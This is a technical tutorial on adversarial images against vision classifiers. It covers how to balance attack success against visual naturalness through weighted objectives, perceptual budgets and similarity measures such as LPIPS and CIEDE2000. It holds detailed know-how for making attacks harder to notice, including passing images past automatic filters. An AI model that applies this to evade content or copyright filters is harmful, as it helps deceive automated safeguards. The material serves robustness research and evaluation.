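# Attack success and visual naturalness in adversarial images: setting the perceptual weight and judging the result

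## What adversarial images are, and what it means for one to look natural

An adversarial image is a picture altered to make a computer vision model, called the victim model, err while a person still sees the original content. Researchers make such images to learn how a model behaves when someone is deliberately trying to mislead it, rather than when it errs by chance. Attackers may make them to get a picture past an automatic filter. Anyone who evaluates adversarial images has to measure both how often the victim model errs and how natural the pictures look to people, and improving one usually worsens the other.

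The standard example of an adversarial image is a photograph of a panda, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to attack the image classifier GoogLeNet. For each value in the photograph, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error. They then moved each value in that direction by the same small amount, about one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), although the two images look the same to a person.

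Such a small change works because it is made to so many values at once. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by εmn. This increase grows with n even though each input moves by only ε, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are linear enough to be vulnerable for the same reason.

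The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the victim model makes the kind of error the attacker intended. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call an attack untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one, such as "dog" for an image of a cat.

An attack's success rate also depends on which images are counted. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack, so the model's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that not every paper requires the starting label to be correct. For instance, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, report 54% success against a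 classifier whose accuracy fell from 97% to 46%. That figure matches the classifier's error rate after the attack, which includes the 3% it already had wrong. The success rate would be about 53% over the images it first classified correctly. The two rates are close only because the classifier made few mistakes before the attack.

### Three families of alteration

The panda belongs to the oldest family of adversarial images, those made with small pixel changes under a norm limit. A norm measures the size of a change. The most common here is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value; ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, and ℓ0 counts how many values changed. The attacker may make any change within a budget ε, often 4/255 or 8/255 for ℓ∞. Carlini and colleagues explain the limit on the grounds that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture really shows. They also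 call this model of the attacker highly limited, and defend it mainly because it is well defined. The effect of a given budget depends on the data. They note that people can often still read a handwritten digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most of the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 unrecognisable.

Unrestricted attacks do not limit how much the pixels can change. They recolour regions, change textures, relight the scene, or redraw the picture with a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators). *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) attributes the shift to these attacks to better defences, because small changes increasingly failed to mislead defended classifiers, especially when the same image had to work on several models. The term "unrestricted" is slightly misleading because the altered image must still show the same thing.

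Physical attacks change the object rather than the camera. The attacker prints a patch or wraps a vehicle in a pattern, which has to work from many angles and distances. Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), who design such patterns for vehicles in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, observe that attackers usually achieve this by loosening the limits on appearance, which tends to make the patterns conspicuous.

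### Three questions behind one word

"Natural" is the usual word of praise for the appearance of an adversarial image, and it can answer any of three questions:

1. Does the image match its original? This is perceptual similarity, and to judge it one needs both pictures.
2. Does the image look unmodified on its own? This is naturalness in the sense that the following sections use. The judge sees one picture and no original.
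3. Does the object look unsuspicious in its scene? This is a question about the thing in the photograph, and the photograph itself may be perfectly genuine.

A relit picture can look natural even when its pixel values are far from the original's. Raising every value in a street photograph by 40 levels out of 255 is five times the change that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows, yet someone who hasn't seen the original may well think the photograph was taken on a brighter afternoon. *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) therefore changes only lightness, arguing that people see the same scene under many kinds of light and have no original to compare. It contrasts this with recolouring attacks, which can produce purple rivers and green skies. *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) justifies its own relighting attack in the same way, arguing that a large change can go unnoticed without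 a direct comparison.

A change of light is plausible in principle, but it looks natural only if the software renders it well. Liu and colleagues relit whole scenes with optimised virtual lamps and had GPT-4o, a 2024 image-and-text model from OpenAI, score the results on a four-point scale. The untouched photographs averaged 3.65, and the relit ones averaged 2.11 in the attack on the smallest classifier. Randomly placed lamps, which were not meant to mislead a classifier, also lowered the score to 2.56, so most of the loss came from the relighting tool rather than the attack.

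Conversely, an altered image can be nearly identical to its original and still look doctored, because the original did. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, asked 346 people to rate pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Untouched photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, averaged only between about 0.6 and 1.0 across six experiments. Many of those photographs are old, low in resolution and oddly lit. Fazlija and colleagues therefore compare altered images with the collection they came from, not with an ideal of photographic realism.

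Whether an object looks suspicious is also separate from whether the image looks natural. Carmakers wrap prototypes in dizzying patterns before road tests. An unedited photograph of such a car passes as natural, but anyone who sees the wrap can tell that someone is hiding something. Xie and colleagues compare these prototypes with "itasha", cars covered in anime artwork. These draw just as many looks, but people attribute them to the owner's taste. An image can also look artificial when the object in it does not look suspicious. The main experiments by Xie and colleagues use scenes from a driving simulator, where a viewer may notice the computer graphics at once and still find the paintwork unremarkable.

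Some studies set out to test one thing and measure another. The user study in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) was meant to check whether the difference in illumination between altered and original images was acceptable. But participants saw each image for two seconds and then scored its artifacts from 1 to 5, which measures how clean an image looks by itself rather than how much it differs from the original.

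Which question to ask depends on who will be looking. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and alters the video to get past a copyright detector. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with odd cropping and a strange border as long as they can follow the fight. The video has to preserve the content, but little else about its appearance matters.

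### What the common scores measure

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images; a higher value means they are more alike. LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between their internal features, so a lower value means they are more alike. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, adopted LPIPS because pixel norms match human vision poorly. In their example images, noise with a small ℓ2 norm is easy to spot, while much larger changes guided by LPIPS are hard to see. Both SSIM and LPIPS need the original image and measure only similarity to it, so a poor LPIPS value for the brightened street does not show whether the street looks real.

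A multimodal judge is a general image-and-text model that an evaluator prompts to score how natural an image looks. It can work from a single image, and what it measures depends on the prompt. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o one image at a time and asked how modified it looked. Xie and colleagues asked the same model about the pattern on a vehicle, giving ordinary objects as examples of a high score and wrapped test cars as examples of a low one. Both groups call the result a rating of appearance, but the scores are not interchangeable.

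A trained evaluator is a smaller network that learns to predict naturalness scores given by people or by a multimodal judge. Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on 5,000 images scored by GPT-4o because they could not build GPT-4o, a closed model, into the optimisation of their patterns. Such a network learns to predict whatever the people or judge were asked to rate, including any errors in their ratings.

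### Why success and appearance compete

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can choose any image available at 4/255, along with many others. If the smaller set contains an image that misleads the victim model, so does the larger set. The best achievable success can therefore only stay level or rise as the budget grows.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, put this in terms of each picture's smallest successful change. Write d\*(x) for the size of the smallest change to picture x that makes the model err. Among the pictures that the model first classified correctly, the ideal success rate at budget ε is then

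ASR\*(ε) = share of pictures with d\*(x) ≤ ε.

Suppose the smallest changes that fool a classifier on five images are 1, 2, 2, 6 and 12, in units of 1/255. An attack with a budget of 4 succeeds on three of them (60%), with a budget of 8 on four, and with a budget of 12 on all five. A large enough budget can erase the image's content. Carlini and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, half the pixel range, is enough to turn any image into a plain grey rectangle, after which no classifier can do better than guess.

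A larger budget permits a more visible change without requiring one. An attack that always looked for the smallest change would leave the first three pictures exactly as they were. Only the pictures it newly succeeded on would look worse, because no smaller change worked on them. Cruder attacks do more damage to appearance. The panda method moves every value by the full step whether or not the picture needs it, so a larger ε makes an error more likely and the change easier for a person to detect, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) noted.

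Wang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to pixel norms and hope to reduce it with a better measure of similarity. A better measure does help, because it steers the attack toward changes that people overlook. But it shifts the trade-off without removing it, because the argument from larger sets applies to any cap, including one on LPIPS or on the range of lightness.

Real attacks only approximate the ideal curve because their search can miss a successful image that exists, so measured success is a lower bound on what is possible. Measured success still usually rises with the budget. In *DRIFT* (2025), a defended classifier's accuracy fell from 76.13% under an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 to 58.62% under 20/255, against an attacker who did not know about the defence. If success drops when the budget rises, Carlini and colleagues advise suspecting a fault in the attack rather than crediting the model.

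A natural-looking attack is not necessarily a weak one. The guarantee compares larger and smaller budgets for the same kind of change, on the same pictures and the same victim model. It does not cover comparisons between different attacks, where one may search better or choose changes that people mind less. Fazlija and colleagues tested ACA, which redraws the picture with a diffusion model, and cAdv, which recolours it. ACA succeeded more often (42.8% against 30.8%) and people rated its images as less modified (−1.16 against −1.67), though neither attack's images came close to passing for real. The researchers conclude that success and human ratings do not correlate across the six attacks they tested. In their averages, however, the more successful attacks tended to look more modified (a rank correlation of about −0.83 between success and human rating), although six attacks are too few to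 settle the matter.

The gap is wider for vehicle patterns. Xie and colleagues designed a pattern that cut a common object detector's average precision from 0.479 to 0.137, and volunteers gave it 6.0 for naturalness. LAP, an older method that starts from cartoon images, only lowered the precision to 0.425 and scored 3.65 for naturalness. The comparison somewhat favors the newer pattern, because Xie and colleagues fitted it to the simulator's scenes but used LAP's existing pattern without refitting it.

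## Combining attack success and visual similarity in one objective

An attack program tries many altered versions of an image and keeps the best one. Usually, one version misleads the victim model more strongly while another looks closer to the original, so the program needs a rule for choosing between them. Attack designers either combine the two scores in a weighted sum, limit the visual change and maximize the model's error within that limit, or first cause the error and then improve the similarity.

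### A weighted sum

The best-known weighted sum is the work of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They wanted the smallest change to a picture x that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label t. An optimiser works by small improvements, and a label offers it nothing to improve, since the answer either is t or isn't. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the label with a quantity that changes gradually. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and picks the label with the highest. Their attack term for an altered picture x′ is

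f(x′) = max(highest logit among the other labels − logit of t, −κ).

With κ at 0, f is positive while some other label leads, and it stops at zero once t has caught up. A larger κ demands that t win by a margin. The attack then minimises

D(x, x′) + c · f(x′),

where D is the size of the change and c is a positive constant. Because c multiplies the attack term, raising it favours success over similarity. A perceptual weight multiplies the similarity term and works the other way round. Dividing the whole sum by c gives f + (1/c) · D, so a c of 10 amounts to a perceptual weight of 0.1. An earlier method by Szegedy and colleagues put the constant on the distance instead, and anyone comparing settings between papers has to check which term carries it.

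Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary, because the first steps of the optimisation moved the image toward misclassification without regard to distance. They concluded that the best choice is usually the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. On 70% of images this gave a change within 5% of the smallest they could get with any c, and on 98%, within 30%.

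The smallest c that works differs from picture to picture, so the program has to search for it. Carlini and Wagner used 20 steps of binary search per picture, each with 10,000 optimisation steps. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a shorter, nine-step version. The search starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by ten after every failure until the attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. For a picture that needs a c of at least 0.35, the search would try 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.4375, 0.381 and 0.353, ending within 1% of the threshold.

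Using the same c for a whole collection, instead of searching for the best value for each picture, would make the attack fail on some pictures and alter others more than necessary. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Models trained to resist attacks often needed higher values. But the search is slow. The Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, while a method that Rony and colleagues designed to work without the constant took less than ten minutes.

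Another way to save time is to adjust the weight during a single run. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) raise the weight on the attack term while the classifier still gives the right label and lower it once the label is wrong. They smooth these adjustments because sudden jumps in the weight made the changes to the picture larger. The procedure works with pixel norms, LPIPS or a measure of colour difference as the distance.

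Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, carried the weighted sum over to LPIPS. Their Lagrangian Perceptual Attack takes its name from a standard technique for turning a strict condition into a cost. It maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, LPIPS(x, x′) − ε),

where L is the margin by which the best wrong label leads the true one, ε is the LPIPS distance they allow, and λ is the perceptual weight. The cost is zero up to ε, so the attack can use the whole allowance for free. Past that point every further unit of LPIPS costs λ. The program starts with λ at 0.01 and runs the optimisation five times, multiplying λ by ten whenever a run ends outside the allowance.

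Even a λ of 100 may leave the image outside the limit ε. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that a method that only penalizes breaking a constraint does not guarantee a result that meets it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore finish by moving any image that exceeds ε back within it. Their search increases the weight on similarity to keep the image within ε, whereas Carlini and Wagner's looks for just enough weight on the attack to produce the error.

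### What a weight means

Suppose an attack minimises its attack loss plus w times LPIPS. Then w is the increase in attack loss that would exactly offset a one-unit reduction in LPIPS. With w = 0.1, a rise in LPIPS from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to the objective. If the same alteration reduces the attack loss by 2, that reduction is about 67 times the added penalty, so the alteration lowers the total despite the visible damage. The two would balance only at a w of about 6.7.

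An improvement of 2 is not unusual if the attack loss is the logarithm of the true label's probability, since the loss falls by that much when the probability drops from 90% to 12%. A perceptual weight of 0.1 therefore doesn't give appearance a tenth of the influence, because the influence also depends on how much each term changes, which depends on the units of both.

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten doesn't change the label it gives any picture, but it makes the attack term, Carlini and Wagner's f, ten times as large, so c has to shrink tenfold to keep the same balance. Rony and colleagues avoid this by dividing the true label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 8, 5 and 2, with the true label first, the ratio is 3/6 = 0.5. Multiplying these logits by ten gives 30/60, which is still 0.5.

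Sometimes no single value of the constant c suits the whole search. One of the attack terms that Carlini and Wagner tested used the target label's probability instead of its logit. Near the original picture, that probability barely responds to small changes, so c must be huge for the search to make any progress. Closer to the target label, the probability rises steeply, and the same c makes the attack term far outweigh the distance term. The average c was about a million. With randomly chosen target labels, this version succeeded on 55% to 71% of MNIST pictures, depending on how pixel values were kept in range, while the logit version succeeded on all of them.

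The appropriate weight also depends on the scale of the distance measure. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, kept Carlini and Wagner's sum but replaced the pixel distance with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look to people. They tried starting constants from 0.01 to 100 for both versions. In their shortest untargeted runs, the best starting constant was 0.1 for pixel distance and 100 for colour distance. Even two versions of LPIPS may have different scales. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances computed with the network AlexNet tended to be about twice those from ResNet-50, so they doubled the distance limit for AlexNet. A reported weight is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the exact form of both terms.

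### Images that no weight selects

Even with the units right, a weighted sum can rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose three candidate images have attack and similarity scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better: A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.5, 0.5) and C (0.1, 0.95). A is the strongest attack and C looks closest to the original, but neither beats B on both scores, and someone who wanted a compromise might well choose B. A weighted sum scores each image as (1 − w) · attack + w · similarity, and no value of w between 0 and 1 gives B the highest score.

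| Perceptual weight w | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.36 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 | A |
| 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 | C, narrowly |
| 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.70 | C |

B's combined score is 0.5 at every weight. It beats A only when w is above 0.57 and C only when w is below 0.47, so it never has the highest score. On a graph of similarity against attack success, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which is at a similarity of 0.575 where the attack score is 0.5. If B's similarity were 0.6, it would have the highest combined score, but only for weights between 0.50 and 0.53, a range that a coarse sweep can easily miss.

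Optimisation researchers have known of this limit for decades, and *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits it to papers from 1985 and 1997. A compromise like B is usually called an unsupported point. *ParetoChat* (2026) notes that weighted sums may miss such points when the choices are discrete or the set of achievable scores is not convex. If all the compromises lie on the wrong side of the line, a weighted sum reaches only the two extremes, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows. So if an evaluator sweeps the weight and the images jump from strong attacks that look ugly to weak ones that look clean, there may still be compromises in between.

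The limit does not apply in the same way to Carlini and Wagner's sum, because their attack term stops at zero. Suppose an attack score of 0.5 is enough to mislead the victim model. A and B then have no shortfall, and C has a shortfall of 0.4. If the program minimises (1 − similarity) + c · shortfall, the totals are 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.05 + 0.4c for C. B has the lowest total for every c above 1.125, because A's attack score above 0.5 no longer reduces its total. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack has a similar cut-off on the similarity term. If it required a similarity of 0.5, it would favour B for any λ above about 1.33. A sum can miss B at every weight only if neither term has a cut-off.

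In practice, attacks also rarely find the best value of the weighted sum, because they improve the image in small steps and stop when no small change helps. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026), a study of structural design, points out that optimizing a weighted sum locally can produce compromises that the exact solution would miss. An image attack may reach something like B for the same reason, but the result then depends on where the search began as well as on the weight.

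### A fixed perceptual budget

A budget selects B without any weight. The program solves

maximise L(x′) subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

so it discards every image that is too far from the original and takes the strongest attack among the rest. If the budget in the example demands a similarity of at least 0.5, A drops out and B beats C by 0.5 to 0.1. Any minimum above 0.2 and up to 0.5 gives the same answer. A lower minimum lets A back in, and a higher one, up to 0.95, leaves only C.

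An image is efficient if no other image improves attack success or visual similarity without worsening the other. By the general result in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), every efficient image is the best choice under some budget on visual change. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) notes that the set of achievable scores need not be convex, but warns that too strict a bound leaves no solution. A budget on visual change always leaves at least one, because the unaltered original is within it. The attack still fails if no image within the budget misleads the model.

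The budget has its own units, but it doesn't require a weight to trade attack success against visual similarity. Multiplying every logit by ten changes neither which images fall within the budget nor which of them scores highest. An evaluator can instead look for the smallest change to each image that makes the attack succeed, which Rony and colleagues describe as a harder but more general problem.

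An attack can easily stay within a pixel-norm budget. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, it takes a step and then clips any pixel value that has changed by more than that. An LPIPS budget is harder to enforce because the permitted images form an irregular region that no simple formula describes. Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (Perceptual PGD), the other attack by Laidlaw and colleagues, handles this by alternating between two approximations.

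The first approximation chooses a step. For a small change δ to the pixels, LPIPS moves by roughly the length of Jδ, where the matrix J records how the network's features respond to each pixel value. If g is the direction in which the attack score rises fastest, the program looks for

the δ that maximises g · δ subject to ‖Jδ‖ ≤ η,

where η is the step size in LPIPS. The solution points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. In words, the step favours changes that strengthen the attack while barely moving the features. Inverting so large a matrix is impractical, so the program estimates the answer with five rounds of a standard iterative method.

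The second approximation brings the image back within budget if the step has taken it over. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways to do this. One uses ten rounds of bisection along the straight line between the original and altered images to find the point where LPIPS equals ε. The other follows the slope of LPIPS downward until the image is within budget, which usually takes two or three steps.

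The method an attack uses to bring images back within the perceptual budget affects its measured success. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked a model they had trained to resist perceptual attacks, using an AlexNet LPIPS budget of 0.5 throughout. Perceptual PGD left the model with 45.2% accuracy when it used bisection and 28.7% when it used a slope-based method. The Lagrangian attack left it with 4.2% and 2.4%, respectively.

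Two attacks with the same budget can also differ in how noticeable their changes are. In a separate test, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered image one after the other and asked whether they were the same. At a budget of 0.5, people answered "different" for 9% of the pairs from Perceptual PGD and 27% of those from the Lagrangian attack, compared with 4.1% for pairs of identical images. An attack may leave part of its budget unused, and LPIPS only approximates what people see.

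A plain budget also doesn't reward an attack for staying well below the cap. Even if an LPIPS of 0.1 would mislead the model, an attack with a budget of 0.5 may return an image at 0.5, because the extra change increases the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

### Success first, then similarity

An attack can avoid that waste by first making the model err and then improving the image's appearance. The faster method that Rony and colleagues published in 2018 does this by adjusting the allowed pixel distance at each step. If the current image doesn't mislead the model, the program increases the distance by a small percentage, and if it does, the program reduces the distance by the same percentage. The image moves back and forth across the model's decision boundary, and the program returns the successful image closest to the original.

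Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to colour. Their alternating method starts from the original picture and repeats these steps:

1. If the image does not yet mislead the model, take a step that strengthens the attack.
2. If it does, take a step that reduces the CIEDE2000 colour difference from the original.
3. Round the result to valid 8-bit pixel values.

At the end, the method keeps the successful image with the smallest colour difference. It never adds the attack loss and the colour difference together, so it needs no weight to balance them. It also scales each step to a set length, so multiplying either one by a constant has no effect. The designer still has to choose the lengths of the two kinds of step, but both are in pixel units.

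Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with a chosen wrong label for each. Every method succeeded on every picture, so the colour differences are directly comparable. Carlini and Wagner's original attack averaged 114.4 in total colour difference. Putting colour distance into the same weighted sum reduced that to 67.8. The alternating method reached 69.5 after 100 steps and 57.1 after 1,000, whereas each weighted sum used nine rounds of 1,000 steps. The alternating method's largest change to any single pixel value was about twice that of the original attack, because it made bigger changes where the colour formula predicts that people will not notice them.

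The result of any rule of this kind depends heavily on what counts as success. An image that only just gets the wrong label may lose it when saved as a JPEG. Zhao and colleagues also required the wrong label to score higher than every other label by a margin, the κ in Carlini and Wagner's formula. Wider margins survived compression better but changed the image's appearance more. For Carlini and Wagner's attack with any wrong label allowed, the average colour difference was 54 with no margin, 159 with a margin of 20 and 242 with a margin of 40.

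The alternating method needs access to the victim model's internals to work out its steps. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, put success first without that access. They distort pictures as if someone had printed them on wrinkled cloth or paper, and use a genetic algorithm to choose the wrinkles. The algorithm keeps a population of eight candidate settings, scores the image each one produces, and combines and mutates the better ones, with up to 350 evaluations per picture. The score, or fitness, has two branches:

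before success: F = (1 − α₂) · attack + α₂ · similarity

after success: F = 1 + η · similarity.

Hu and colleagues use an attack score that rises as the model's confidence in the true label falls, and they rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. They measure visual similarity with the weighted average (1 − α₁) · SSIM + α₁ · (1 − LPIPS). They set α₁ to 0.7 and α₂ to 0.3.

Under this rule, no failure can outrank a success. A failure's fitness is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 1. A success gets at least 1, and more if η and its similarity are both above zero. For example, a failed image with an attack score of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.98 gets 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.96. With η at 0.5, a successful image with a similarity of only 0.30 gets 1.15 and ranks higher. Because the rule sets no minimum standard of appearance, the algorithm will return an ugly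 image if it is the only success. An evaluator who needs a minimum has to add a budget.

Hu and colleagues report no value for η, but any positive value gives the same ranking, with successes above failures and the successes ordered by similarity. The value could affect the search only if the algorithm picks parents in proportion to their fitness rather than by rank.

The influence of the perceptual weight α₂ depends on how much the similarity and attack scores vary, so a setting of 0.3 may not make similarity count for 30% of the fitness. If the similarity of the failed candidates runs from 0.85 to 0.95 and their attack scores run from 0.1 to 0.9, similarity can shift the fitness by 0.03 and the attack score by 0.56. More importantly, α₂ appears only in the first branch, which scores images that have not misled the model, so raising it cannot make the algorithm prefer a better-looking success.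 It only reorders the failures, which affects which wrinkles the algorithm builds on before it finds a success. This need not improve appearance, and in Hu and colleagues' test a larger α₂ generally went with more successes and lower naturalness scores.

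## Choosing the measure of visual similarity

The distance or similarity score in an attack's objective determines which changes are penalised least. An attack constrained by a pixel norm tends to spread faint noise over the whole picture, while a colour formula steers it toward colour changes that the formula rates as small. The usual measures are pixel norms, PSNR, SSIM, the colour distance CIEDE2000, LPIPS and DISTS. All of them compare the altered image with its original, which suits some attacks and not others.

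### Measures computed from pixel values

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the ℓ2 norm on a logarithmic scale. For 8-bit images it is

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE),

where RMSE is the root of the average squared difference between pixel values. A higher PSNR means a closer match. If every value moves by 8 levels, the RMSE is 8 and the PSNR is 30.1 decibels. Because PSNR depends only on the RMSE, it ranks the altered versions of a picture exactly as ℓ2 does.

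Neither measure accounts for where the changes are or what pattern they form. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) give blur as a well-known example of this failure in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Blurring a picture changes its look a great deal but produces only a small ℓ2 distance from the original. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance, though the picture looks almost the same.

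*Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that PSNR and RMSE can disagree with human judgement. It compares two adversarial versions of one photograph. The first uses the method behind the panda image, with a step of about 10 brightness levels, and the second uses an attack that bends the picture slightly. The first is slightly closer to the original by both measures, with a PSNR of 28.35 against 27.36 and an RMSE of 9.8 levels against 10.9. But people who compared each version with the original preferred the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means harder to notice, they gave it 0.58 and the first 0.33. Both changes were noticeable, but these scores put the second in the grade "slightly annoying" and the first in "annoying".

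Pixel norms work best for comparing one noise attack at several budgets, because the noise pattern stays much the same and only its strength varies.

SSIM looks at small windows of the two images. In each window it uses the means μ, the variances σ² and the covariance σxy of the pixel values:

SSIM = [(2μxμy + c₁) / (μx² + μy² + c₁)] · [(2σxy + c₂) / (σx² + σy² + c₂)].

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, prevent division by numbers near zero. The final score is the average over all windows.

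SSIM suits noise attacks on pictures with large smooth areas, where people see noise much more easily than in textured ones. If an attack adds random noise of plus or minus 8 levels, SSIM drops to about 0.51 in a patch of clear sky whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 2, but only to 0.98 in a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 40. PSNR is 30.1 dB in both patches.

SSIM is sensitive to misalignment. If a striped shirt moves sideways by the width of one stripe, every light pixel in the original lines up with a dark one, and SSIM falls close to −1 even though the shirt looks the same. Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed for cases where geometric distortion is a large factor. Many programs also compute SSIM on a greyscale copy, so the score doesn't reflect changes in hue that leave brightness unchanged.

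Colour distances start by converting each pixel to Lab, a colour space with one coordinate for lightness (L), one running from green to red (a) and one from blue to yellow (b). Equal distances in Lab look roughly equally different. The older formula, CIE76, is simply the straight-line distance √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²). CIEDE2000 corrects it by splitting the difference into lightness (L′), vividness or chroma (C′) and hue (H′):

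ΔE = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC′/S_C) · (ΔH′/S_H)].

The divisors S depend on the colours being compared. S_C, for example, grows with chroma, so the same change in chroma counts for less in a vivid red than in a grey. The last term is a correction for blues.

An example from Liu, Zhou and colleagues shows why raw pixel values are a poor guide to colour. A pixel changes from (217, 199, 133) to (218, 200, 114) in red, green and blue. The largest change is 19 levels, in blue, but with the usual weights for converting colour to grey, the pixel's brightness falls by only 1.3 levels. A 19-level change in green would have changed the brightness by 11 levels, yet an ℓ∞ limit treats the two changes as equal.

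CIEDE2000 suits recolouring attacks and attacks that use noise hidden in colours, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues. But it compares images one pixel at a time, so a smooth tint and a scatter of coloured specks can have the same total colour difference even though only the specks look like damage.

### Measures computed from network features

LPIPS avoids some of these problems by comparing what a trained image classifier computes from the two pictures:

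1. Run both pictures through the classifier and record its features at several layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, with one number per channel at each position.
2. Scale the numbers at each position so that they form a vector of length one.
3. Subtract one picture's vector from the other's, multiply each channel by a learned weight, and square the length of the result.
4. Average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

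In symbols, with ŷ and ŷ′ for the scaled features of the two pictures,

d(x, x′) = Σ_l (1 / H_lW_l) · Σ_h,w ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ_l,hw − ŷ′_l,hw)‖²,

where H and W are the height and width of layer l's grid, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel.

The weights come from human choices. Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected 484,000 answers, each taking about three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, warping, JPEG compression and shifts in colour or lightness, as well as the flawed output of 96 small networks. They kept the patches small so that people would judge fine detail rather than the meaning of the scene.

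During training, LPIPS measures the distance from an original patch to each of two distorted versions, and a small extra network uses these distances to predict which version people judged closer to the original. Training adjusts the channel weights to improve that prediction. The standard version keeps the classifier itself fixed, so LPIPS has only 1,472 learned weights when it uses the VGG network.

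Zhang and colleagues scored each measure by the share of people who agreed with its choice, so a measure that picked the left patch got 80% if four out of five people also picked it. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time by this standard. ℓ2 reached 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%, while three classifiers reached between 67.0% and 68.9% with their weights unadjusted. Learning the weights from human choices added only 0.3 to 1.5 points on the output of real image-processing programs, so most of the advantage of LPIPS comes from the classifier's features.

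None of the distortions were adversarial, but LPIPS also did well when Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on adversarial images. Their same-or-different test covered seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. That correlation was calculated from averages for the 21 combinations of attack and strength, so it is weak evidence of how well LPIPS ranks individual images. LPIPS gave similar distances to attacks that people noticed about equally often, while pixel norms gave very different ones. LPIPS is therefore the better choice when an evaluation has to measure noise, recolouring and slight warping on one scale.

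Papers don't all compute LPIPS the same way, so it helps to check the formula before borrowing a limit from one. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the learned weights and take the square root of the sum, so their limit of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 in the formula above with all weights set to one.

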